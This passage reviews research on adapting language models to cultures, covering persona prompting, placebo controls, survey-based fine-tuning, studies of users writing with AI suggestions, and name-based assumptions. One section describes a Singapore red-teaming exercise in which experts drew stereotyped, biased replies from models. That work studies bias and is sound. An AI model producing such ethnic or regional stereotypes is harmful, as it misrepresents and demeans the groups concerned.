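Asking a question in a culture's language does not reliably adapt a model to that culture, so researchers have tried more deliberate methods, such as describing a person or group in the prompt, training the model further on selected examples, or supplying documents along with the question. Each method uses proxies to decide who belongs to the culture and what to tell the model about it, and the test of success also uses proxies. If the method and the test draw on the same survey, a higher score may show only that the model has become better at answering that survey.

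### Describing a person in the prompt

Socio-demographic prompting means telling a model a person's country, religion, age or similar attributes and asking it to answer accordingly. Tao and colleagues' prompt about an average person from a named country is a simple version. Some newer prompts add warnings. Yao and colleagues asked models for the values widely shared in a culture, "avoiding stereotypes". When they gave a model one person's profile, they told it not to claim that the profile determined the person's beliefs. Such instructions can help only if the model can distinguish a stereotype from an accurate generalisation.

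AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tested a more detailed kind of prompt in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They matched each of 303 Egyptian respondents from the World Values Survey with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They gave models these attributes and the person's region, then asked 30 survey questions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one that person had given in the survey. To focus on differences between the countries, they left out questions that both members of a pair had answered identically.

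They also introduced anthropological prompting, in which they tell the model to think like an anthropologist who has done long fieldwork. The model has to consider how the question looks to an insider and to an outsider, and how the person's background, experiences and surroundings might affect the answer. They tested this on GPT-3.5, in English, for the Egyptian respondents. The share of exact matches rose from 24.4% to 28.4%, and a score that gives partial credit for near misses rose from 0.483 to 0.510. The results also became more even across social classes and education levels.

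The gain may come mostly from letting the model reason before it answers, not from the anthropological content of the prompt. The ordinary prompt told the model to reply with only the number of an option, while the anthropological prompt let it reason first. A third prompt that asked for reasoning but did not mention fieldwork would have separated the two effects. The low scores are also hard to interpret. Two Egyptians with the same six attributes may give different answers, so even a perfect model would get many wrong.

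Socio-demographic prompting can improve results, but the effect depends strongly on the prompt's wording and the model family, according to *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), which tested seven models on seven datasets. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of introducing a person from an American racial and gender group. The prompt could assign the role directly ("You are..."), describe a third person, or present the details as an interview. It could identify the group with a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", with survey-style labels, or with a name such as "Ms. Hernandez".

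Prompts that used interviews and names produced fewer stereotyped self-descriptions and brought survey answers closer to those of real Americans. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts that models wrote as Hispanic people were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. OLMo-2-7B simulated people better than Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size.

### A placebo for prompts

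When a prompt mentions Japan, a model's answers may change because of what the model has learned about Japan, or because it reacts to any extra detail. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) tested for the second possibility by also using prompts with details unrelated to culture, much as medical researchers give some patients a placebo.

The experiment used nine types of cue. Four indicated a culture: a country, a personal name, a favourite food and a word for a relative. For Japan, the first three were "Japan", "Hiroshi" and "sushi". The other five were placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each type had 30 examples, and each example appeared in five wordings.

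The questions came from four datasets, with 50 from each. Two were supposed to depend on culture. EtiCor covers etiquette, and the task in CALI is to judge whether one statement follows from another, with separate answers for the United States and India. The other two, science questions from MMLU and everyday moral judgements from ETHICS, were supposed to be neutral. Llama 3 (8B), Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each answered 30 × 9 × 5 × 50 × 4 = 270,000 prompts.

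To measure how much a type of cue affected the answers to a question, Mukherjee and colleagues counted how many of the five wordings led to each answer for each of the 30 cues, then took the variance of these counts across the cues. If every country led to "acceptable" all five times, the variance would be 0. If half the countries led to it five times and half never did, the variance would be 6.25. The answers of a model that used the cues sensibly would vary most when a cultural cue accompanied a question about etiquette, and hardly at all when the cue was a house number or the question was about chemistry.

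Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The other three models varied about as much with irrelevant cues as with cultural ones, on both kinds of dataset. Naming a country or a food changed as many as 15 of Llama's 50 science answers. "India" changed seven of them and "biryani" changed 14, although both cues point to the same place. Disease cues affected Llama's science answers more than any other type.

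The models' explanations show how this happens. One question was whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses because one admired them. When the prompt described a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama checked the sentence's grammar and called it acceptable, but for a learner of Java it treated the question as a moral one and called the act unacceptable.

#### How a placebo changes the estimate

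The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about Japanese etiquette under three conditions:

| Added to the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The person lives in Japan | 68 |
| The person lives at number 8 | 65 |

A study without a placebo would credit the country with the whole improvement:

68 − 60 = 8 points

Comparing the country with the house number gives a smaller effect:

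68 − 65 = 3 points

The other five points come from adding any personal detail, perhaps because it makes the model follow the instructions more closely. A placebo can also increase the estimate. If the house number had reduced the score to 55, the estimated effect of naming Japan would be 13 points. One placebo isn't enough, because different irrelevant details can affect the score differently. If 30 house numbers gave scores from 61 to 70, the score of 68 with Japan named would not be unusual.

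#### What the experiment rules out

Mukherjee and colleagues mainly measured whether answers changed, not whether they improved. EtiCor has correct answers only for large regions and CALI only for two countries, so they could not score most of the 30 countries separately. Their result is a serious problem for studies that treat any change as a sign of cultural sensitivity, but less so for studies in which the answers move towards a particular country's survey results. When Tao and colleagues named Jordan, for example, GPT-4o moved most of the way to Jordan's position on the cultural map, which a random disturbance is unlikely to cause.

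The design also has some flaws. The kinship cue for Japan was "Qi", which looks like the Mandarin word for wife; the Japanese word is "tsuma". GPT-3.5 extracted the final answers from Llama's and Mistral's longer replies and got three wrong in a sample of 50, and these errors add some variation. The neutral datasets were not entirely neutral. GPT-4's answers to ETHICS varied most on dilemmas that different cultures might reasonably resolve differently.

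An early version of the paper questioned cultural prompting as a way both to detect bias and to align models. In the published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their doubts to detecting bias in models that are unstable when given arbitrary cues. This narrower claim is easier to defend given GPT-4's results, and researchers can test for such instability before they interpret any cultural effect.

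*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) applied the same idea to GPT-4o and Claude on text-rating tasks. Irrelevant details sometimes shifted the ratings more than demographic ones did. But the shifts did not depend consistently on which detail was given, so the paper concluded that demographic prompts have a more systematic effect. A larger model can therefore pass one version of the placebo test even if irrelevant details easily change its ratings.

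### Guessing the country from the answer

A model may imitate a group badly because it has only stereotypes of that group, or because writing a convincing imitation is hard. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, 2025) tried to separate these explanations by reversing the task, giving models a person's behaviour and asking which country the person was from.

The behaviour was failing to understand something. Fifty readers from India, Mexico and the United States had marked the passages they found incomprehensible in 57 English book reviews. Pandey and colleagues also had four models mark the same reviews as if they were readers from each country. They then showed each model a set of marked passages, real or simulated, and asked it to rank the three countries. A model scored 1 for putting the right country first, 1/2 for second place and 1/3 for third. Guessing gives an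 average of:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61

If models use stereotypes, they should recognise each other's imitations more easily than they recognise real readers. Aya-23, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 mostly did. GPT-4o recognised real readers more easily, but only when it judged the passages from a single review. The paper's abstract attributes this advantage with real readers to models in general, but the detailed results support it mainly for GPT-4o.

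When Pandey and colleagues combined everything one reader had marked across all the reviews, the models did little better than guessing. The models may not be at fault, because whether someone recognises a baseball term depends on what they have read and watched, and their country may be a poor guide to that. But the simulations did ignore such differences between readers. Every model marked "FDA", the American drug regulator, as incomprehensible even for readers whose history suggested that they knew American culture well.

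### Demographic profiles and 23 models

Companies increasingly use language models to rate texts, for instance to decide whether a comment is offensive. People disagree on such judgments, so a developer might ask the model to judge as a member of a particular group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether that works. They used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had judged how intimate, offensive or polite tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails were. They defined the groups by gender, age, race and education, not by country.

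Each rating was on a five-point scale. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the whole spread of a group's ratings with the probabilities that a model gave to the five options. For each of the first four points on the scale, they took the share of ratings at or below that point and subtracted the model's share from the people's. They ignored the signs of these differences, added them up, and converted the total into a score:

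score = 1 − total / 4

A score of 1 means that the two spreads are identical. In one example, four women and Llama 70B rated a comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies:

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama, asked to judge as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

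The profile greatly changed the model's judgement, but the score rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the women disagreed with each other and the model had moved from one side to the other.

The study tested 11 models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model that only continues text how to follow requests. It also tested a twelfth model after tuning but not before. Without a profile, the tuned models matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college graduates better than people with less education. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 untuned models, but its average effect on the 12 tuned models was close to zero.

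That average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles brought tuned models closer to white people, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education, but moved them away from Black people, Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The loss was largest for offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, which fits the results for race better than those for education.

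Their explanation is that a profile makes a tuned model predict more offence, whoever the person is. Women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the mean on a scale from 0 to 1, but the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the mean, and the matching profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Profiles also raised the models' politeness ratings, but this brought them closer to people's, because the models had been rating emails as less polite than people did.

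This resembles a placebo effect, since much of the change doesn't depend on which group the prompt names. Testing an irrelevant profile, such as one that gives a favourite planet, would have shown how much of the change any profile would produce. The effects are also small on a scale from 0 to 1, and all the texts were in English. Still, anyone who uses a profile to stand in for Black raters should first check that it doesn't make the match with their ratings worse.

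### Personas built from values

Demographic attributes are an indirect way to predict opinions, and researchers can describe a person's values instead. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, did this with the World Values Survey. To simulate Moldova, they:

1. drew a sample of Moldovan respondents
2. turned each person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into a short written description
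3. asked a model to answer other survey questions as the person described
4. averaged the model's answers over the whole sample.

The tests covered 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, and ten countries, most of them at the edges of the map. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted the national average better than prompts that named the country or listed demographic attributes. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually get wrong, such as Ghana. Adding nationality made a large difference to demographic personas but only a modest one to value personas. A country's name seems to work partly as a rough summary of values, so it is less useful once the prompt states those values directly.

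The simulated populations still agreed with each other too much. A simple remedy is to flatten the model's probabilities, but this also moves the average. If a model gives 90% to the highest option, any probability that moves elsewhere goes to a lower one. Abels and colleagues therefore added a second adjustment:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(β × answer)

Here p is the model's original probability for an answer. A larger T spreads the answers out, and β restores their original average. The adjusted answers varied about as much as people's do.

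The method needs individual answers from the population it is meant to simulate, so it can't help with a group that nobody has surveyed. The test questions also come from the same survey as the personas. They were different questions, but someone who says that God is very important in their life will tend to answer other questions about religion predictably. An ordinary statistical model might predict those answers equally well, but Abels and colleagues compared their personas only with other prompts. They have good evidence that stated values are more informative than demographic labels, but it doesn't show that a model with a Ghanaian persona would give a Ghanaian better advice.

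### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the user doesn't have to supply a description. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) presented a low-cost version in *CultureLLM*, which later researchers have often used as a starting point. They chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, migration and security, and had GPT-4 rephrase them to produce more examples, each keeping the original answer. Raters gave a sample of the rephrasings 4.6 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, though one of the paper's own examples changes making one's parents proud to bringing "vanity" to them.

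Li and colleagues used language as the demographic proxy and trained nine versions of GPT-3.5, at a cost of about six dollars each. The Arabic version learned the average answers of Jordan and Iraq. It was trained to agree strongly that men make better political leaders than women, while the English version was trained to disagree. Each version learned a single opinion per question, however much the respondents had differed.

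Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 sets of texts in the nine languages, 68,607 texts in all, rather than on the survey. The models had to detect offensive language, hate speech, threats, spam and similar content. Their average score was 8.1 percentage points higher than the original GPT-3.5's and about as high as GPT-4's. A single model trained on all nine sets of answers gained just over four points.

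Testing on different material avoids the most obvious circularity, but makes the result harder to explain. It isn't clear why the average Turkish opinion on migration would help a model detect spam in Turkish. Li and colleagues appeal to a psychological theory that attitudes and behaviour are consistent. They also mention that GPT-3.5 often avoided a verdict, for example by saying it needed more context, while the trained models answered directly. A model could learn to be direct from any set of short questions and answers.

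#### A second look at the recipe

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, applied the same method to smaller open models and counted invalid replies, such as nonsense or answers that ignored the instructions. They also added Greek as a tenth culture. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with F1 as a percentage:

| Version | F1 before | F1 after | Invalid before | Invalid after |
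|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without instruction tuning | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| With instruction tuning | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |

Invalid replies became less common in both versions, but the tuned version did not improve at the task. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned to follow instructions from the survey data. They also tested every trained model on every culture. If the model had learned something about Korea from the Korean training, the Korean version should have done best on Korean texts. They found no such pattern in Llama.

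They summarise this comparison in a single number. For each culture, they divide the score of the matching model by the best score that any of the ten models achieved on that culture's texts, and then average the results:

distinctiveness = average of (matching model's score / best model's score)

A score of 1 means the matching model is best every time. The tuned Llama scored 0.76 with survey data alone. When Adilazuarda and colleagues added the etiquette stories from NormAd, it scored 0.89, and its F1 rose to 40.9% from either 28.0% or 29.6% (the paper gives both figures for survey data alone). They take this as evidence that stories about concrete situations keep cultures more distinct than survey answers do.

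But ten identical copies of one model would also score 1, because each copy would tie for the best result on every culture. A rise from 0.76 to 0.89 could therefore mean that the ten models became either more specialised or more alike. The higher F1 is better evidence that the stories helped, but Gemma-2-9B gained less than one point and Qwen2.5-7B's score fell slightly.

Training can also damage a model's other abilities. On MMLU, the Llama model scored 45.4% before training, 42.8% after training on the survey, and 19.6% after training on the NormAd stories alone. With both kinds of data, it scored 50.4%. Adilazuarda and colleagues think models trained on the stories alone became worse at following instructions, so these changes in score don't necessarily mean the model lost or gained scientific knowledge.

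#### Training on text in the local language

AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained further on Arabic and English text, allows a test with less overlap. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared both models with the survey respondents from Egypt and the United States. With Arabic prompts, the partial-credit score for Egyptians rose from 44.7% for Llama 2 to 49.5% for AceGPT. With English prompts, the score for Americans fell from 63.9% to 54.6%.

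The training used Arabic as a proxy for culture and the test used Egyptian opinions, so the gain didn't come from training on the survey itself. The gain was modest, and AceGPT still matched Americans better than Egyptians. Its match with Americans fell by more than its match with Egyptians rose, which suggests that the training may have made the model worse at simulating survey respondents in general, as well as more familiar with Egypt.

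### Community posts, local raters and added documents

Survey answers contain little about customs, which CultureBank instead collects from posts on TikTok and Reddit. It summarizes the posts as short descriptions of what people in a group do, which developers can use to fine-tune a model. The objection that such collections mostly record stereotypes is especially serious here, because fine-tuning makes the model more likely to repeat those stereotypes, and doing so would raise its score on a test made from similar posts.

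Developers can also train models on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. With local raters, this approach could capture aspects of tone that no questionnaire covers. The raters then become the demographic proxy, so a model trained on the choices of students in Lagos will suit people like them. Testing the model with older people in Kano might reveal this bias, but testing it with a second group of raters recruited in the same way would not.

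Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. Li and colleagues tested a simple version by looking up each culture on Wikipedia and adding the information to GPT-3.5's prompt. This barely changed the result. CultureLLM beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 points without the Wikipedia information and by 7.94 with it. This is a weak test of retrieval because the researchers added general information about a culture instead of searching for passages relevant to each text. An article about Turkey, for example, is unlikely to explain a particular Turkish insult.

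NormAd suggests how much retrieval could help if it always found the right passage. The best scores were far higher when the prompt contained the relevant rule of etiquette than when it named only the country. However, the rules and the correct answers both came from the Cultural Atlas, so a model with perfect retrieval would repeat the Atlas's mistakes and still get full marks.

### Looking inside the model

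How to adapt a model to a culture depends partly on what information about that culture it already contains. If the model has the relevant information but fails to use it, a better prompt may be enough; otherwise it needs training or documents. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that an Arabic prompt activates the part of a model that stores knowledge from Arabic text, but they tested this only by looking at the model's answers, not its internal representations.

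Ying and colleagues' study of neurons in two small models went further, but it found only a correlation between the activity of certain neurons and questions about the local country. Establishing a cause requires intervening in the model's activity.

One technique for this works with the whole pattern of activity instead of single neurons. Researchers record a model's internal values for many prompts that mention a country and for the same prompts without it, and average the difference. They can then add that difference while the model answers a new question:

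new values = original values + strength × average difference

If the answers move towards those of people in that country, the difference contains something about the country. Like prompting experiments, this one needs a placebo, because adding any large disturbance to a model's internal values will change its answers. A difference calculated from house numbers could serve as one. Researchers would also have to test the difference on topics they had not used to calculate it, since one calculated from prompts about Japanese food might represent the food rather than Japan in general.

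Comparing a model before and after a stage of training is easier but gives less detail. Occhipinti and colleagues compared pairs of models this way and traced the uneven effect of demographic profiles to instruction tuning. They couldn't tell which part of that training was responsible, so developers don't yet know what to change.

### Scoring with the same proxy

The experiments differ in how much the adaptation and the test have in common:

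| Method | Source of the adaptation | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropological prompting | Backgrounds of survey respondents | The same people's survey answers |
| Value personas | World Values Survey | Other questions in the same survey |
| CultureLLM | World Values Survey, averaged by language | Labelled texts in the same language |
| AceGPT | Arabic and English text | Egyptian and American survey answers |
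| NormAd with the rule supplied | Cultural Atlas | Cultural Atlas |

Training and testing a model on the same survey is reasonable when the goal is to fill in missing survey answers. It becomes a problem when researchers then describe the model as better aligned with a culture, because the test can't detect anything the survey leaves out. The World Values Survey remains a common choice. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses fine-tuning to reduce misalignment, calls the survey particularly suitable because its fixed options make it easy to compare the spread of people's answers with a model's.

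A model can match a population's answers to every survey question and still misrepresent how those answers go together. Williams, Weeber and colleagues point out in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that researchers usually check each question separately, and they propose checking the relationships between answers as well. Suppose half of a population approves of divorce and the same half approves of abortion. A model that simulates 1,000 respondents could reproduce both percentages while assigning the two opinions at random. Only about 250 of its respondents would then approve of both, instead of 500, and about 500 would approve of only one, which nobody in the real population does.

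A stricter test would use different proxies for adapting a model and for scoring it. Researchers could train a model on survey answers from Jordan, then ask Jordanians to compare its advice on a family dispute with the original model's. CultureLLM's open-ended test came nearest to this. Li and colleagues wrote 65 questions with GPT-4 and compared the trained models' replies with the original models'. The trained models did better in eight of the nine cultures, but the judge was Gemini Pro, another language model, rather than people from those cultures.

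## What happens when people use these systems

Testing a model without users can't show what people accept, ignore or correct. In their 2024 survey, Adilazuarda and colleagues noted a lack of studies of people using particular applications. Researchers have since run a few such studies, and the most detailed are about writing.

### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all from Prolific. Participants wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The tasks follow Hofstede's "cultural onion", a model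 of culture as visible layers of symbols, heroes and rituals around a core of values.

Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without AI suggestions. In the final sample, 36 Indians and 29 Americans had suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans did not. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o offered up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab or ignore by typing on. GPT-4o's instructions named no country, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested.

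This study also uses country as a demographic proxy. Agarwal and colleagues kept only people who had spent their whole lives in one of the two countries, and acknowledged that neither country has a single culture. To check that the groups differed, they gave everyone a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire after the writing tasks. The two groups' averages differed significantly on eight of the ten values, all except benevolence and self-direction. This is a useful check that many studies omit, but it doesn't show that nationality caused the differences. The groups also differed in gender, since 72% of the Indian participants were men, compared with 48% of the Americans.

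#### Time saved

Suggestions reduced the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract states that Americans gained more efficiency.

That claim depends on a different measure, which divides a writer's speed by the number of suggestions he or she accepted. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in a typical task and Americans 19%, so Indians scored lower. But the measure uses the writer's whole speed, including words typed without help. Suppose two people both write 0.4 words per second, and one accepts four suggestions while the other accepts five. Their scores are:

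0.4 / 4 = 0.10 and 0.4 / 5 = 0.08

The second person appears to benefit less from each suggestion, although nothing in these numbers shows how much either person benefited.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. They tested this difference on 100 random resamples of the data from each country, treating each resample as a new observation. With this method, drawing more resamples could make almost any difference significant. The spread of the resampled percentages suggests that the gap is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the suggestions were a poor match for Indian users, but not that those users saved less time.

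#### What changed in the texts

Agarwal and colleagues turned each text into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. They then scored the similarity of every Indian text to every American text on the same topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

Scores like these can be misleading. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) found that an apparent convergence among Reddit users came mostly from changes in the length of their comments. However, it found no risk of this error in the studies that used a commercial embedding model to compare groups at one point in time, and the texts in this experiment were of similar length. A more serious problem is that the experiment's significance test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they came from only 118 people. The similarity did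 rise, but the uncertainty is larger than the experiment's reported figures imply.

A rise in similarity also doesn't show which group's writing became more like the other's. If everyone accepts phrases from the same model, their texts will become more alike even if nobody writes more like an American. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and then the reverse. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the paper doesn't test whether one is reliably larger. Indians also took more of their text from the model (53% compared with 42%), which could explain some of the difference.

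Other results support a shift towards American writing. Indians used a narrower range of words than Americans when writing unaided, but suggestions widened their range to match the Americans', which stayed the same. A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for texts written with suggestions. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "India" every time would have scored 55% on the emails written with suggestions, so they showed little trace of the writer's nationality. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the shift, because Indians' grammatical errors did not fall significantly.

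Agarwal and colleagues also read the Indian texts for cultural detail. One person writing about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, who had AI suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An unaided writer explained how to make biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". They say the biryani essays written with AI did not mention regional varieties, but the one they print mentions Hyderabadi biryani, so the contrast is less clear than they claim.

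There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, while none without suggestions did. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without. The share who chose Christmas was almost the same, at 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without. Agarwal and colleagues consider these numbers too small for firm conclusions.

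### Indirect Americans and direct Japanese

The Indian experiment can't separate the effect of a Western model from the effect of any model whose style differs from the user's. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested mismatches in both directions. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language, to ask for a favour, express disagreement or refuse a task. They wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could request a complete draft and edit it as they liked. One draft was direct and the other indirect.

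The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of indirectness per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them when they wrote unaided. The table shows how the count changed when participants had a draft:

| Writers | With a direct draft | With an indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Each group changed most when the draft's style was foreign to it. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence, but simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. On average, participants' final emails consisted of 87% to 95% draft text. If the rest keeps the writer's own style, then roughly:

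change = share of draft text × (draft's score − writer's usual score)

Suppose a Japanese writer normally uses 8 markers per 100 words, while a direct draft has 4 and an indirect one has 8.3. If 90% of the email comes from the draft, the direct draft lowers the writer's score by 3.6 and the indirect one raises it by 0.27. The writer accepts both drafts equally in this example, but the direct one is further from the writer's usual style. The actual Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one.

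The result still matters because it means people mostly sent what the model had written. It also suggests that homogenisation doesn't require a Western model, since an indirect draft made Americans write less like Americans.

Everyday effects are probably smaller, because the experiment used the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast from the output of three models. Models also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese user would often get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment. Nobody sent the emails, so the study can't show how a supervisor would have reacted. The analysis also leaves out people who did not request both drafts. Among participants who completed the tasks, 97% of the Japanese requested both, but only 64% of the Americans did. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to express what they really felt or did not trust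 AI with delicate matters.

The two experiments show that AI assistance can make individual texts less culturally distinctive. The larger fear is that cultures themselves will become more alike. Sakai and colleagues suggest that recipients might gradually adjust their expectations to the emails they receive, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that homogenised text could end up in the training data of later models. Both ideas are conjectures, because each experiment covered a single session and did not test how participants wrote afterwards.

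### From a name to a guess about a person

A writing assistant can influence users without any information about them. Chatbots often have at least the user's name, because people sign emails, paste in their CVs or use a product that remembers personal details. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested what models infer from a user's name.

They took the 30 most common first names from each of 30 countries in a dataset of Facebook users, 900 names in all. They gave four open models a prompt that began "My name is", followed by a name, and then asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals or traditions. They also asked the same questions without a name. Another language model judged whether each reply favoured a particular country, and its verdicts were right for 95% of a sample that people had checked. The effect of a name is:

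effect = share of replies favouring the name's country − the same share without a name

Korean, Russian, Indian and Japanese names led to the strongest assumptions. With Korean and Russian names, the share of Llama's replies that favoured the matching country rose by about 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and sometimes made replies less likely to favour the matching country than a prompt with no name. A smaller test of GPT-4o-mini gave similar results. These differences are not visible in averages, and for questions about clothing the typical share rose only from about 7% to 12%.

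Many names belong to more than one country, and the models tended to favour one of them. Replies to users called Maria favoured Mexico 11.5% of the time, Brazil 3% and Portugal 0.8%. Replies to users called Mark favoured the United States about ten times as often as Canada.

This is how a demographic proxy becomes a guess about a person. In a study of many people, a name can be a reasonable way to estimate which group they belong to, and researchers can report how often it is wrong. A chatbot applies the same inference to one user, who receives either a suitable answer or an unsuitable one. The guess also has two steps, from the name to a culture and from the culture to what the user wants. Suppose 70% of users with a certain name grew up in Korea, 60% of those want Korean recipes when they ask what to cook, and nobody else with the name does. A chatbot that always suggests Korean food will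 suit:

0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of them

It would be wrong for most users with that name, even though most of them are from Korea.

The study tested only models, so it shows that they make assumptions but not whether users mind. Some people may be pleased to get recipes from home. The four open models were also fairly small and dated from 2025 or earlier. Pawar and colleagues treated each country as one culture, which doesn't account for a user who moved abroad as a child.

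### What local experts found

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. It brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the results for four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

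The experts first discussed which biases mattered most in their countries, starting from BBQ, a benchmark of social biases in the United States. BBQ has no category for caste, which the Indian experts considered a priority, or for regional stereotypes within a country, which five of the nine national groups put among their top three. Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young.

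The experts then wrote prompts that an ordinary user might write, instead of trying to trick the models. One asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes. A benchmark of direct questions about ethnic groups could easily miss this, because the prompt doesn't mention ethnicity. But one reply is weak evidence, because a model that assigned the three names at random would produce this arrangement one time in six. Testers would need to repeat the prompt many times.

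Experts at the in-person event flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators confirmed 1,335 of them. The annotators accepted 49% of the flagged replies in English and 67% of those in the regional languages. IMDA takes the gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the experts' language skills also affected the result. These percentages don't show how often the models were biased, because they leave out replies that nobody flagged. Participants also earned points for successful prompts, and some prompts forced the model to choose, such as one that asked whether the prettiest person was from Seoul or one of two other regions.

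The exercise is therefore better evidence of which stereotypes models can produce than of how often they produce them. It also shows that people disagree about what counts as a stereotype. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged the reply for ignoring the rest of India, but IMDA notes that many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

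Governments have continued this kind of work. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom on how to test models in different languages.

### Adapting wrongly and not adapting

A chatbot that ignores a user's background can also cause problems. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested this with units of measurement, which have a correct answer for each country. The models could often work out a user's background from clues in the conversation but failed to use the local units in their answers. This test also involved no users, but a real user would have to convert the figures. Together with the study of names, it suggests that models may adapt when the right answer is uncertain, such as what a person likes to wear, but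 fail to adapt when it is clear.

The two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let p be the probability that a guess about the user is right, B the benefit of adapting correctly and C the cost of adapting wrongly. Adapting is better than giving the standard answer when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, a chatbot should adapt whenever it is more than 50% sure. That may be reasonable for units, where a mistake is obvious and easy to correct. If a wrong guess does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should adapt only when it is more than 80% sure. This might apply to advice about marriage, because a user whom the chatbot wrongly assumes to be religious could be offended or receive harmful advice. None of the studies described here measured these harms and benefits, so the percentages are only illustrative.

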